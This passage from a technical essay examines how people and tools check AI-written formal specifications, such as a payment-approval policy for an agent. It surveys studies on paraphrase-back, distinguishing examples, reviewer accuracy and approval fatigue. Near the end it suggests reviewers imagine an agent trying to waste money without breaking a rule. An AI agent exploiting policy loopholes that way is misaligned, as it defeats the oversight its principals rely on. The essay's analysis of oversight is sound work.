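- The agent may pay an invoice if its due date is now or later.
- The agent may not pay an invoice with an amount above 5,000 unless somebody has approved that invoice.
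- The agent may ask for approval at any time.

A judge that compares this with the manager's request should give roughly these results:

| Request | Paraphrase | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices "that are due" | Due date is now or later | Warning, and a real error |
| "Every Friday" | No mention of a day | Warning, but the calendar program takes care of it |
| "More than 5,000 euros" | Each invoice above 5,000 | Match, although the manager meant each supplier |
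| Nothing about duplicates | Nothing about duplicates | Match, although the agent can pay twice |

Paraphrase-back would probably catch the translation slip, which all the tests without a trusted program missed. It is less certain to catch a mistake about what the limit applies to. If the paraphrase reads "payments above 5,000 need approval", it is as vague as the request, and nobody will notice the mistake. The words "an invoice" and "that invoice" at least give the manager a chance to object that the limit should apply to the supplier's total. The paraphrase also has no currency, because the formula has none. If the paraphraser added "euros", it would hide the possibility that the payment tool counts in cents.

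Even a perfect paraphrase would not prevent the duplicate payment. A paraphraser could add that this policy lets the agent pay the same invoice any number of times, but it would have to choose that fact from everything else the policy permits, without knowing what the manager would object to.

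## Checking a specification with concrete examples

Even a precise paraphrase describes a general rule, so the office manager still has to work out what the rule would do with real invoices. It is often easier to start with the invoices. Suppose one supplier has sent two bills for 4,000 euros each, both due this Friday. The manager can decide whether the agent should pay them or ask first without reading a formula or noticing that "more than 5,000 euros" could mean several things.

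A specification covers an unlimited number of cases, so judging it as a whole means thinking of the ones where it might go wrong, while judging a single case only takes an opinion about that case. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues cite psychological research to support using concrete examples. According to this research, most people understand an abstract idea better if they start from examples, and seeing two contrasting examples side by side helps them notice details they would otherwise miss.

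### Ask, discard, repeat

Several tools now use roughly the same procedure:

1. A language model writes several candidate specifications of the request.
2. A solver looks for a distinguishing example, which is a concrete case that the candidates treat differently.
3. The user decides what should happen in that case.
4. The tool discards the candidates that disagree with the user and returns to step 2, until at most one candidate is left.

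For two candidates A and B, the solver searches for a case that satisfies

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B),

meaning that one of them permits it and the other forbids it. If no such case exists, the two have the same meaning, and the tool can drop either one without asking anything.

This procedure, unlike a vote, can succeed even if most candidates contain the same mistake. In the exercise about the last drop in a list, a user who rejects the answer −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] removes all eight translations with that mistake.

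The best question splits the candidate specifications about evenly, because either answer then rules out about half of them. Narrowing n candidates to one this way takes about log₂ n answers, or four for 16 candidates and ten for 1,000.

Suppose a model has written 16 policies for the Friday payments, all of which compare dates in the right direction. Eight apply the 5,000-euro limit to each invoice, four to each supplier's total and four to the day's total. Within each group of four, the policies differ in whether the limit includes tax and whether a payment of exactly 5,000 euros needs approval. All the invoices below are due.

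| Case | Manager's answer | Policies left |
|---|---|---|
| Two 4,000-euro invoices from one supplier | Ask first | 8 |
| Two 4,000-euro invoices from different suppliers | Pay both | 4 |
| One invoice for 4,500 euros plus 900 euros tax | Ask first | 2 |
| One invoice for exactly 5,000 euros, tax included | Pay | 1 |

The first answer removes every policy with the per-invoice limit, including the one the translator originally chose. The last answer removes a translation mistake, since the request clearly required approval only for amounts above 5,000 euros. The manager doesn't have to know which of the four questions are about ambiguities and which are about translation mistakes.

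A question can't always rule out half the candidates. If no two candidates permit the same case, a "no" answer rules out at most one of them, so narrowing 16 candidates to one may take 15 questions.

### TiCoder and its successors

TiCoder, developed largely at Microsoft Research, was an early system of this kind for language models. It chooses among candidate programs instead of specifications, so it needs no solver. A model writes tests, TiCoder runs every candidate on them, and the user sees the test that divides the candidates most evenly. In Lahiri's example, the user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder shows the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the result [2, 2], and the user answers "no", which means that the result should not contain repeats.

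The first paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used simulated answers and left a study with people for later. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reported a study with 15 programmers. Each programmer did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five or report that there was none. One assistant only displayed the five programs. Another first asked whether two tests were right and removed the programs that did not match the answers. The third gave only the tests' inputs and asked for the correct outputs.

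Participants were right 40% of the time with the plain list, 84% with the yes-or-no questions and 64% when they had to supply the outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of question, and the questions didn't noticeably increase the time they took.

The study had only 15 results per assistant. Nine of the participants came from universities, though Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. The researchers also picked tests they knew would remove at least one faulty program, which a tool can't guarantee in practice. Even so, the tests seem to have helped people think as well as shortening the list. Participants with the plain list struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up an example of their own.

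Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on two collections of short programming tasks, using a correct program to answer questions in place of the user. Before any questions, GPT-4's first suggestion was right for 67% of tasks in one collection. This rose to 82% after one yes-or-no answer and 84% after five, so nearly all the benefit came from the first question. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points across all models after five answers. But the figures in its results table average about 33 points when the simulated user corrects wrong outputs, and 26 when it just answers yes or no.

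Later tools apply the idea to specifications. Monty, the tool for Java conditions by Liu and colleagues, asks the user its question at the end. It keeps the most promising formula that the existing program satisfies and the most promising one that the program violates, then finds a case on which they differ. For the method that inserts an element into a list, that case is inserting a null. Monty uses the user's answer to choose between the formulas, so it doesn't have to assume that the program is right.

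### ARTEMIS and the cost of many candidates

Requirements for safety-critical systems can have dozens of readings. One aviation requirement from Lockheed Martin calls for the software to "latch an autopilot pullup" when sensors exceed their limits, but does not specify when the pull-up must start or how long it must last. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool for requirements like this.

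ARTEMIS has a model split the sentence into parts and rewrite each part in a restricted form of English that translates directly into temporal logic. The user confirms that the parts leave nothing out and then, for each part in turn, judges short runs of the system. For the pull-up phrase, each run shows only whether the pull-up is on or off at each step. Separating the model's nine readings of this phrase takes three questions. LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares two candidates at a time, could need eight.

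Mendoza and colleagues used 218 requirements from five real-world datasets, which cover a medical ventilator, robots in the nuclear industry, aircraft control, an indoor positioning system and a mixture of other devices. They report two main results:

- **Accuracy:** A method succeeded on a requirement if at least one of its ten candidates matched a specification that experts considered plausible. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best other method. With GPT-4.1, the ratio was 1.43.
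- **Effort:** ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 answers for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The largest saving on a single requirement was a factor of 10.83, but the average was 1.74, or 2.52 for requirements with more than ten candidates.

A program rather than a person answered these questions by consulting an expert's specification, so the answers were never wrong. The effort figures therefore count questions but don't measure how hard they are for people. The runs were at least short, averaging about three steps and three variables. Generating them took 19 seconds on average and about 40 minutes in the worst case.

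A system can even begin without a translation of the request. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a program lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes more than five million, and discards those that conflict with the user's judgments of example runs. In the paper's example, the user wants a robot to deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. When the user rejects the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", the program discards formulas that require only an eventual delivery.

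When the program compared its current formula with every other remaining candidate, it found the right meaning for all 36 target formulas. The longest targets took about 21 answers on average, including ten about randomly chosen runs. Halving the roughly four million candidates with each answer would take 22 answers, but many of those formulas mean the same thing. The answers were again simulated, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people and unreliable answers to future work.

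### How people did in the Brown University study

Prasad and colleagues tested their tool, PICK, with people recruited online, all of whom had some programming experience. PICK shows two cases at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one or marks it "unsure". The study covered text patterns, access policies and temporal logic.

For the patterns and policies, one group chose directly from a list of candidate formulas. A second group judged cases with the formulas visible, and a third did so with them hidden. Each group had 50 people. The table shows the share who reached the right answer.

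| Task | Chose from formulas | Judged cases, formulas visible | Judged cases, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: calendar dates (no candidate is right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
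| Policy: network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging cases gave better results on every task, though for variable names and network equipment the differences could be due to chance. Showing the formulas as well made no significant difference.

In the first task, the pattern should match words with a *b* in every even position. The most popular wrong choice matches only words of even length. This error is easy to miss when reading the formula, but trying "aba" reveals it, because that word should match and doesn't. Experience didn't prevent such errors. Of the 13 people in the first group who regularly used such patterns, none got both the word task and the date task right.

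For temporal logic, the researchers used sentences about coloured lights from two earlier studies. People who were not assumed to know the logic judged cases and were right 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in those studies. The comparison favours PICK, because the trained participants had to write a formula themselves, while PICK's participants only had to judge cases and the right formula was always among the candidates.

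The success rates are still low for a decision that a gateway will enforce. On the access policies, 30 to 40% of the people who judged cases failed. But people who chose from the formulas tended to pick one that was nearly right, while those who judged cases were two to four times as likely to end with no policy at all, which is inconvenient but can't be put into force by mistake.

These were short textbook policies, and real ones can cover hundreds of roles. Longer policies are harder to read, but a case for this kind of policy is still one person asking to do one thing to one resource, so the method may have a larger advantage on long policies. It is less suitable for database queries, because the user may have to check whole tables to judge whether a query's output is right. Participants in an earlier study of a tool called APEL found this difficult even with small databases.

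### When no candidate is right

The procedure can only find a specification that is among the candidates. In ARTEMIS's tests, the model produced up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, but for 14% of the requirements none was plausible. Mendoza and colleagues therefore added the experts' specifications to the candidates so they could measure effort on all the requirements. A user with a new request has no correct specification to add, though newer models would probably produce plausible candidates more often.

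Roy and Huang's long list has limits too. They gave their program the size of the target formula to within one symbol. They also tried letting the user describe the requirement in words and leaving out formulas that didn't fit. Accurate descriptions reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. With inaccurate ones, the program found the right meaning in only 54 to 74% of runs, because the description could exclude the right formula before the program asked any questions.

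Judging concrete cases can reveal that none of the candidate specifications is correct. In the date task, all four candidates were wrong, and most people who judged cases rejected them all. Of the 50 people who chose from formulas, 19 picked a pattern that accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. A user who rejects every candidate has to reword the request, and PICK then reuses the earlier answers to check the new candidates.

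A tool that stops as soon as one candidate policy is left might choose one that survived only because the others failed, without the user having approved anything it permits. PICK therefore requires the user to have accepted at least one case that the surviving policy also accepts. Prasad and colleagues also suggest that, for critical uses, the tool could keep showing cases that this policy permits and cases that it forbids.

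### When an answer is wrong

People misjudge cases, especially unusual ones. If a user gets each answer wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all k answers are right is (1 − e)ᵏ. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 answers. In the Brown study, people who reached the right temporal formula gave a median of 8 to 16 answers, depending on the task.

| Error rate per answer | 4 answers | 11 answers | 16 answers |
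|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 57% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 31% | 19% |

In the strict version of the procedure, one wrong answer is enough to discard the right specification. Efficient questions make the mistake harder to notice. With 16 policies and four questions that each halve the remaining candidates, every possible series of answers leads to exactly one policy. If the manager answers one question wrong, the answers still look consistent, and the tool selects a wrong policy.

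The remedy is to ask more questions than strictly necessary. PICK discards a candidate only after two answers count against it, where there are enough differing cases to allow this. In early trials, when one answer was enough to discard a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two reduced the share who did so by 27% on average. The extra questions mean more work for users. With only three candidate formulas about a red and a blue light, people who reached the right one needed a median of eight answers, whereas perfectly halving the candidates with each answer would take two.

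Another way to add repetition is to test each difference with three separate cases and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). For four differences, this raises the chance of getting them all right from 66% to 89%, but it requires up to 12 answers instead of four. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A manager who misunderstands what "due" means will probably give the same wrong answer in all three cases, so repetition helps more with slips of attention than with confusion.

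The form of the question also affects how accurately people answer. In the TiCoder study, one task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the result 0 agreed that it was correct. When participants had to supply the result, half incorrectly wrote 3. Recognising the right answer was easier than producing it, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been suggested. On another task, both suggested results were wrong and everyone rejected them.

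An "unsure" button also helps, because a user who has to guess may remove the right candidate. A visible list of earlier answers helps too. PICK lets users change those answers, and correcting a wrong answer can restore a candidate that it removed.

### Cases that never come up

A solver that compares candidate specifications finds only the cases on which they disagree. If all 16 candidate payment policies permit duplicate payments, the user will never be asked about one.

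Models can suggest further cases from the request alone. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language for specifying how things may relate to one another, such as people and courses. GPT-5 wrote examples that each requirement should permit and others that it should forbid, and software ran them against specifications. When the prompt included sample tests, 96% of GPT-5's tests were valid. The rate fell to 46% without them, mostly because of syntax errors.

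The researchers then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. With one permitted and one forbidden example per requirement, the tests missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average. With five of each, they missed 6.4%.

One of their requirements is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5's permitted example was a student enrolled in a course, and its forbidden example was a professor, not a student, enrolled in two courses. The most common wrong specification that the students wrote was that no professor may be enrolled in anything. It passes both tests, but it wrongly forbids enrolling a professor who is also a student and wrongly allows enrolling someone who is neither. The examples miss both faults because they include neither kind of person.

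The tests can also contain the same misunderstanding they are meant to catch. In the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues", "colleagues" was intended to mean professors who teach a course together. Like many students, GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor, and it wrote wrong tests in all three runs. The 6.4% excludes such requirements because Cunha and Macedo counted only those for which every test was valid. With a new request, nobody knows which tests are valid, so the user should approve them before relying on them.

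Random test cases catch fewer wrong specifications than chosen ones. Roy and Huang also ran a version of their program that stopped after comparing its formula with only three rivals. In simulated settings such as an office and a taxi service, 135 of 320 runs ended with a wrong formula. Sixty random tests per formula exposed 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. Comparing against every rival produced the right formula for all of these targets, but only because the right formula was among the candidates.

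Someone or something has to propose the duplicate-invoice case. The manager might do so, since PICK lets users edit the cases they see, and a case with two identical 4,000-euro invoices from one supplier needs only a small change to become one where the same invoice arrives twice.

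## What people catch when they review a specification

The office manager can answer a tool's questions about individual payments without judging the policy as a whole. Greenlight still requires that judgement, because somebody has to approve each policy before it takes effect. The approval protects the office only if that person would have rejected a bad policy. Several experiments have tested whether people reject bad specifications when these are mixed with good ones.

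### Two experiments with capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express numbers and time limits. Each specification restricted how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants saw the starting position and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, no plan could meet it, or it was too weak because it allowed a losing plan.

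On average, reviewers were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty.

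Participants also usually approved specifications, whether they were valid or permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although a single losing plan makes a specification invalid. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong.

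Siu and colleagues also searched a decade of research for papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to improve people's accuracy with active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Participants had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. They scored 66%, or 67% if software also checked that their routes obeyed the specification, compared with 62% for a control group that drew nothing. These differences could be due to chance, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent.

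The exercise may even have misled some people, because three good routes are easy to find and reassuring but don't rule out a bad one. Without the software check, 34% of the routes broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it.

The average across all the groups was 65%, which looks much better than 45%, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

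| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

A rough correction for guessing is to measure how far people got from chance towards a perfect score. That gives 18% for 2023, (45 − 33) / (100 − 33), and 30% for 2024, (65 − 50) / (100 − 50). The remaining gap is hard to interpret. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up, which probably raised the average, but they also used longer specifications, which may have lowered it. With only two answers, participants also got credit for rejecting a specification for the wrong reason. That's reasonable when judging an approver, because the bad policy doesn't take effect either way.

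In 2024, people did about equally well on valid and invalid specifications, without the earlier bias towards approval. That bias reappeared in later work on machine-written conditions.

### Reading formulas and writing them

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the logic rather than overlooking a case. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misread LTL after a robotics researcher made an error while introducing it in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice. They tested two classes of students and 29 researchers who had seen LTL before. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

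| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People are better at reading LTL than at writing it, which is an argument for letting a machine write the formula and a person check it. But the reading scores may overstate how well people understand the formulas. As Greenman and colleagues point out, someone can turn "Red U Green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" means in LTL.

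In LTL, that formula requires the green light to come on at some point. Half of the 2021 class and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 showed signs of missing this. The same misreading could matter for payments. In everyday English, "hold the payment until I approve it" allows that the manager may never approve it, but under LTL's "until", a payment that is never approved violates the formula.

People also often left out "always" when writing formulas, and when reading them they sometimes supplied one that wasn't there. Without its G ("always"), the printer formula from earlier becomes request → F grant, which covers only a request at the first step, so a printer that ignored every later request would comply. A reviewer who reads in the missing "always" will approve a formula far weaker than the one they think they have read.

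Readers of Z, an older specification language, had similar trouble. Siu and colleagues summarise experiments by Vinter and co-authors in which computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a formula described familiar things. In a more favourable study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, but 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. A payment policy contains many familiar words, such as "due" and "approved", so its readers may well rely on the usual meanings of those words and overlook how they are used in the formula.

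People do better when they judge a specification against one concrete sequence of events. Greenman's participants also judged whether single runs satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed those judgments and found that they were usually right, though less often when the run broke the formula.

### Programmers checking machine-written conditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone approving a model's draft. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a condition on the result. The examples came from a collection that Endres and colleagues had built with older OpenAI models. Half the conditions were wrong because they were too strong, rejecting at least one correct output.

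The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct conditions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice with such conditions predicted who did well.

The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the answer should be [1]. The wrong condition required [1, 1] because it kept repeats from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

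Wrong conditions can also be too weak, and there is less evidence on whether people catch these. The programmers rated how completely each condition described its function. For correct conditions, their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of damaged programs the condition could catch.

Most of the conditions came with an explanatory comment in English. Comments with exactly the same meaning as the condition didn't significantly improve accuracy. When comments left out part of the condition, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without any comment, and confidence went up. The drop from no comment could be chance, but the difference between incomplete and exact comments was statistically significant. An approver who gets a short, friendly summary of a policy may therefore be worse off than one who gets no summary.

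These rates allow the same calculation as for paraphrase-back. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 specifications are wrong and a reviewer performs like the average programmer in this experiment:

| | Wrong specifications | Correct specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 49 | 235 |
| Reviewer approves | 51 | 665 |

Of the 716 approved specifications, 51 are still wrong, so the review has only lowered the error rate from 10% to about 7%. It has also sent back 235 specifications that needed no correction. The experiment used small functions with one condition each, so real policies could be harder to check. But the programmers were judging somebody else's function, and people may be more alert to mistakes in rules about their own money.

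### Plans that looked sensible

Plans in plain language are easier to read than formulas, but people still trust bad ones. In a small study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged short plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants judged 76% of them correctly. They still misjudged 12% of another set of plans, even though the display showed whether each plan was right, and why, before they answered.

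He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people whether they trusted an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Depending on the task and how much control people had, 75 to 97% of their judgements were right for the three tasks that started with a sound plan, and 3 to 27% were right for the three that started with a flawed plan.

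One flawed plan, for a request to make two currency transactions, put both into one step, although the tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never completed both transactions when it ran the unedited plan, yet at most 20% of the people who saw that plan distrusted it. People had more reason to trust the credit card plan, which also had flaws but led to the right result in more than 70% of unedited runs.

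People's edits improved the currency plan only a little, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale. They also lowered the average scores of plans that had been perfect, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Any checks that a policy has already passed should therefore run again after a reviewer changes it.

### How often people press "approve"

Outside experiments, most approvals people give AI agents are for single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

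Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't risking their own work. But the decline fits older research. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites findings that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly and watch automation less closely when busy with other tasks.

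A similar change seems to occur over longer periods. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, in *Habituation at the Gate*. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Their approval of code from human contributors fell over the same period. The researchers conclude that habit under a growing workload fits the data better than well-founded trust alone.

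Approving a policy is a rarer and larger decision than approving a command, and people seem to treat it differently. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes. These rejections show that users don't approve everything by reflex, but not how many flawed plans they catch, because some users may have rejected a plan after changing their minds.

This is a reason to review a policy carefully once rather than answer a long series of questions about payments. It also means an overcautious policy has a hidden drawback. If the agent applies the 5,000-euro limit to the day's total and asks every Friday about bills that are fine, the manager will get used to saying yes.

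### Reasons to expect better

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments had to predict everything that could happen under unfamiliar rules, in a game they had just learned. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that this demands an unusual amount of information from the reviewer. The office manager's task is easier in one respect, because comparing "the due date is now or later" with how the office pays its bills requires no prediction. No participant in the experiments above reviewed a specification of something they wanted themselves, so the results may underestimate how well a manager would do.

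This defence works better for some errors than for others. The manager has to predict what the rule will do to see that a limit on each invoice lets three smaller invoices through.

People can also review in groups. Organised reviews at Bosch found most of the recorded defects. If reviewers each caught 49% of wrong specifications and made independent mistakes, three of them would catch 87% (1 − 0.51³). But people share blind spots, as models do. When only 10% of reviewers notice an error, as with the repeated elements, three independent reviewers would catch it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Three reviewers would also raise more false alarms than one. At the programmers' rates, at least one of the three would object to 60% of correct specifications. A team can presumably dismiss many of these objections by discussing them, which it can't do by only counting votes.

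The form of the specification could also affect what reviewers catch. Engineers using NASA's tool FRET write requirements in FRETish, a restricted English with separate fields for parts such as the condition, timing and response. Mavridou gives this example in *Let's speak FRETish*: "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". FRET translates such sentences into logic by fixed rules, so the reviewer reads the specification itself rather than a model's description of it.

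Filling in the fields also exposes ambiguities in ordinary English. One aircraft requirement describes how the autopilot should change state "when the pilot is in control". An engineer has to decide whether that means the whole time the pilot is in control or only the moment the pilot takes over, and whether the change must be instant. FRET can then look for conflicts between requirements. Two of the autopilot's rules sent it to different states if the pilot was in control while the sensors were working normally, though neither rule looks wrong when read alone.

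Project teams told NASA that FRETish was clearer than ordinary requirements and forced them to think about meaning. Those comments are encouraging, but they don't measure how many errors a reader catches. FRETish also clarifies only what its fields cover, which includes timing but not whether a spending limit applies to an invoice or a supplier.

Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, make a related case for named fields. They had models turn business questions, such as what happens to profit if marketing costs rise, into specifications with fields for the objective, scope and constraints. About 52% were correct at first, and targeted repairs raised this to 80%. A missing constraint leaves a visible gap in a particular field of the specification, whereas finding one when models wrote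 program code directly meant reading the code line by line. This should help human reviewers as well, though the repair results don't test that.

A shorter specification also gives reviewers less to read. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, can replace hundreds of conditions on individual functions. For example, the invariant "The office has never paid the same invoice twice" covers every way a duplicate could arrive, and the manager can judge it at once, though somebody still has to think of it.

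### What to show a reviewer, and what to ask

In Kaufman and Murali's follow-up interviews, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They did well on conditions they could compare with the description clause by clause. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. They often worked through an example that would break the condition, but usually only after they suspected the condition was wrong.

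This suggests showing the reviewer each sentence of the request next to the part of the specification that implements it, with the specification written in complete, exact English and any unmatched parts marked. The reviewer should also see examples of what the specification permits and forbids, as Siu and colleagues recommend. Cases near a boundary are the most useful, because ordinary ones look the same under a good policy and a bad one.

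"Do you approve this policy?" is a poor question, because it invites the reviewer to look for reasons to say yes. One participant in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal", obeying the specification while trying to get caught. The office manager could do the same with questions like these:

- If the agent wanted to waste our money without breaking a rule, what would it do?
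- Which payment that we need to make would this policy block?
- What has gone wrong with our payments before, and would this policy have stopped it?

Asking "are you sure?" adds little, since people in these experiments were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

None of the experiments tested these questions, so the following table is an estimate of how they would work on the Friday payments.

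| Flaw | Comparing the request with an exact paraphrase | Looking for a way to waste money |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed date comparison | Likely to find it | Likely: pay bills weeks before they are due |
| Limit applies to each invoice | Might find it, if the paraphrase contains "each invoice" | Likely: pay one supplier in several smaller amounts |
| No rule on duplicates | Won't find it, because both texts leave it out | Might find it, especially if it has happened before |
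| Payment tool counts in cents | Won't find it | Won't find it |

Someone who reads only the formula could easily miss the reversed date, because `>=` and `<=` look alike. The problem with cents doesn't show in the policy, but the manager would discover it on the first Friday, when the agent asked for approval of every bill above 50 euros.

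## Putting the checks in order and deciding who approves

None of the checks described so far would reliably catch all three flaws in the Friday payments. The table below shows their results and those of a trial run on past payments, a check explained later in this section. Most entries are estimates from working through the example.

| Check | Reversed date comparison | Limit applies to each invoice | No rule on duplicates |
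|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the request before translation | No | Likely | Unlikely |
| Solver tests for contradictions and rules with no effect | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a trusted payment program | Yes | If the program adds up each supplier's invoices | If the program blocks duplicates |
| Second translation, compared by a solver | Likely | If the translations choose different readings | Unlikely |
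| Round trip through English | No | Unlikely | No |
| Paraphrase-back with a judge model | Likely | Unlikely | No |
| Distinguishing examples | If one candidate has the right comparison | If the candidates differ on it | If somebody proposes the case |
| Reviewer compares the request with an exact paraphrase | Likely | Perhaps | No |
| Reviewer looks for ways to waste money | Likely | Likely | Perhaps |
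| Trial run on past payments | Yes | If the records show when the manager asked questions | If the office once refused a duplicate |

The last column is the weakest because the request doesn't mention duplicates. If the manager adds "never pay the same invoice twice" to the request, a policy without that rule is no longer faithful, and paraphrase-back would probably reveal the omission. It therefore makes sense to check the request for omissions before translating it.

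### A workable order

1. Somebody who knows the work lists what has gone wrong before, and the user adds the missing rules to the request.
2. A tool looks for readings that would lead to different results. The user answers its questions and rewords the request.
3. A model writes several translations. Software tests each one for contradictions and compares them with one another.
4. Paraphrase-back compares the chosen specification with the request.
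5. The user reads the paraphrase and judges concrete cases, mostly ones close to a limit.
6. The specification runs on past data, then on live data without blocking anything.
7. A named person approves it, and enforcement begins.

The automatic checks come first to save people's attention for the full review. If anyone edits the specification after step 3, it goes back to that step. The approver should see how many earlier drafts failed.

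### What each approver knows

AWS says its policy service is meant for security, compliance and operations teams. The person who approves a rule may therefore not be the person who wanted it, and no one involved knows everything relevant to the rule.

| Approver | Knows | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User, here the office manager | What the payments are for | What the formula permits |
| Specialist in the policy language | What the formula permits | Which reading the office wanted |
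| Domain expert, such as an experienced bookkeeper | What usually goes wrong with payments | Mistakes in the formula |
| Language model | Both texts, at very little cost | Errors it shares with the translator, and anything unwritten |
| People affected, such as suppliers | Harm that the user doesn't feel | The user's reasons, and errors in their own favour |

Suppliers belong in the table because their interests differ from the manager's. If the manager goes on holiday for three weeks, every bill that needs approval waits, which matters little to the office but could be serious for a small supplier. However, a supplier has no reason to object to being paid twice, so affected people are useful for suggesting cases but shouldn't make the final decision.

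An AI model is a poor choice as sole approver, especially if it also wrote the specification. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026), a programmer had one coding agent write a stock-control program, a formal model of it and a proof. Eisele points out that the same misunderstanding can appear in all three.

Approval is easier to assign if we split it into two claims. The user confirms which of the listed invoices should be paid, which should be held, and which need a question answered first. The specialist, or a solver, confirms that the formula gives those results. Neither person needs to understand the other's part. The remaining risk is in the cases nobody listed, and the bookkeeper is most useful for finding those.

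### How aviation assigns the task

Aircraft makers have divided up this work for decades. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) treats validating the requirements and verifying the design as separate jobs. According to *Release of ARP4754B* (Balashova, 2024), the standard recommends that requirements at Levels A and B, the two most serious levels, be validated by someone independent of their author. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The previous version called for at least three validation methods at Level A: tracing the requirement to its source, an engineering review, and analysis, modelling or testing. The current version makes the third optional if the first two are enough.

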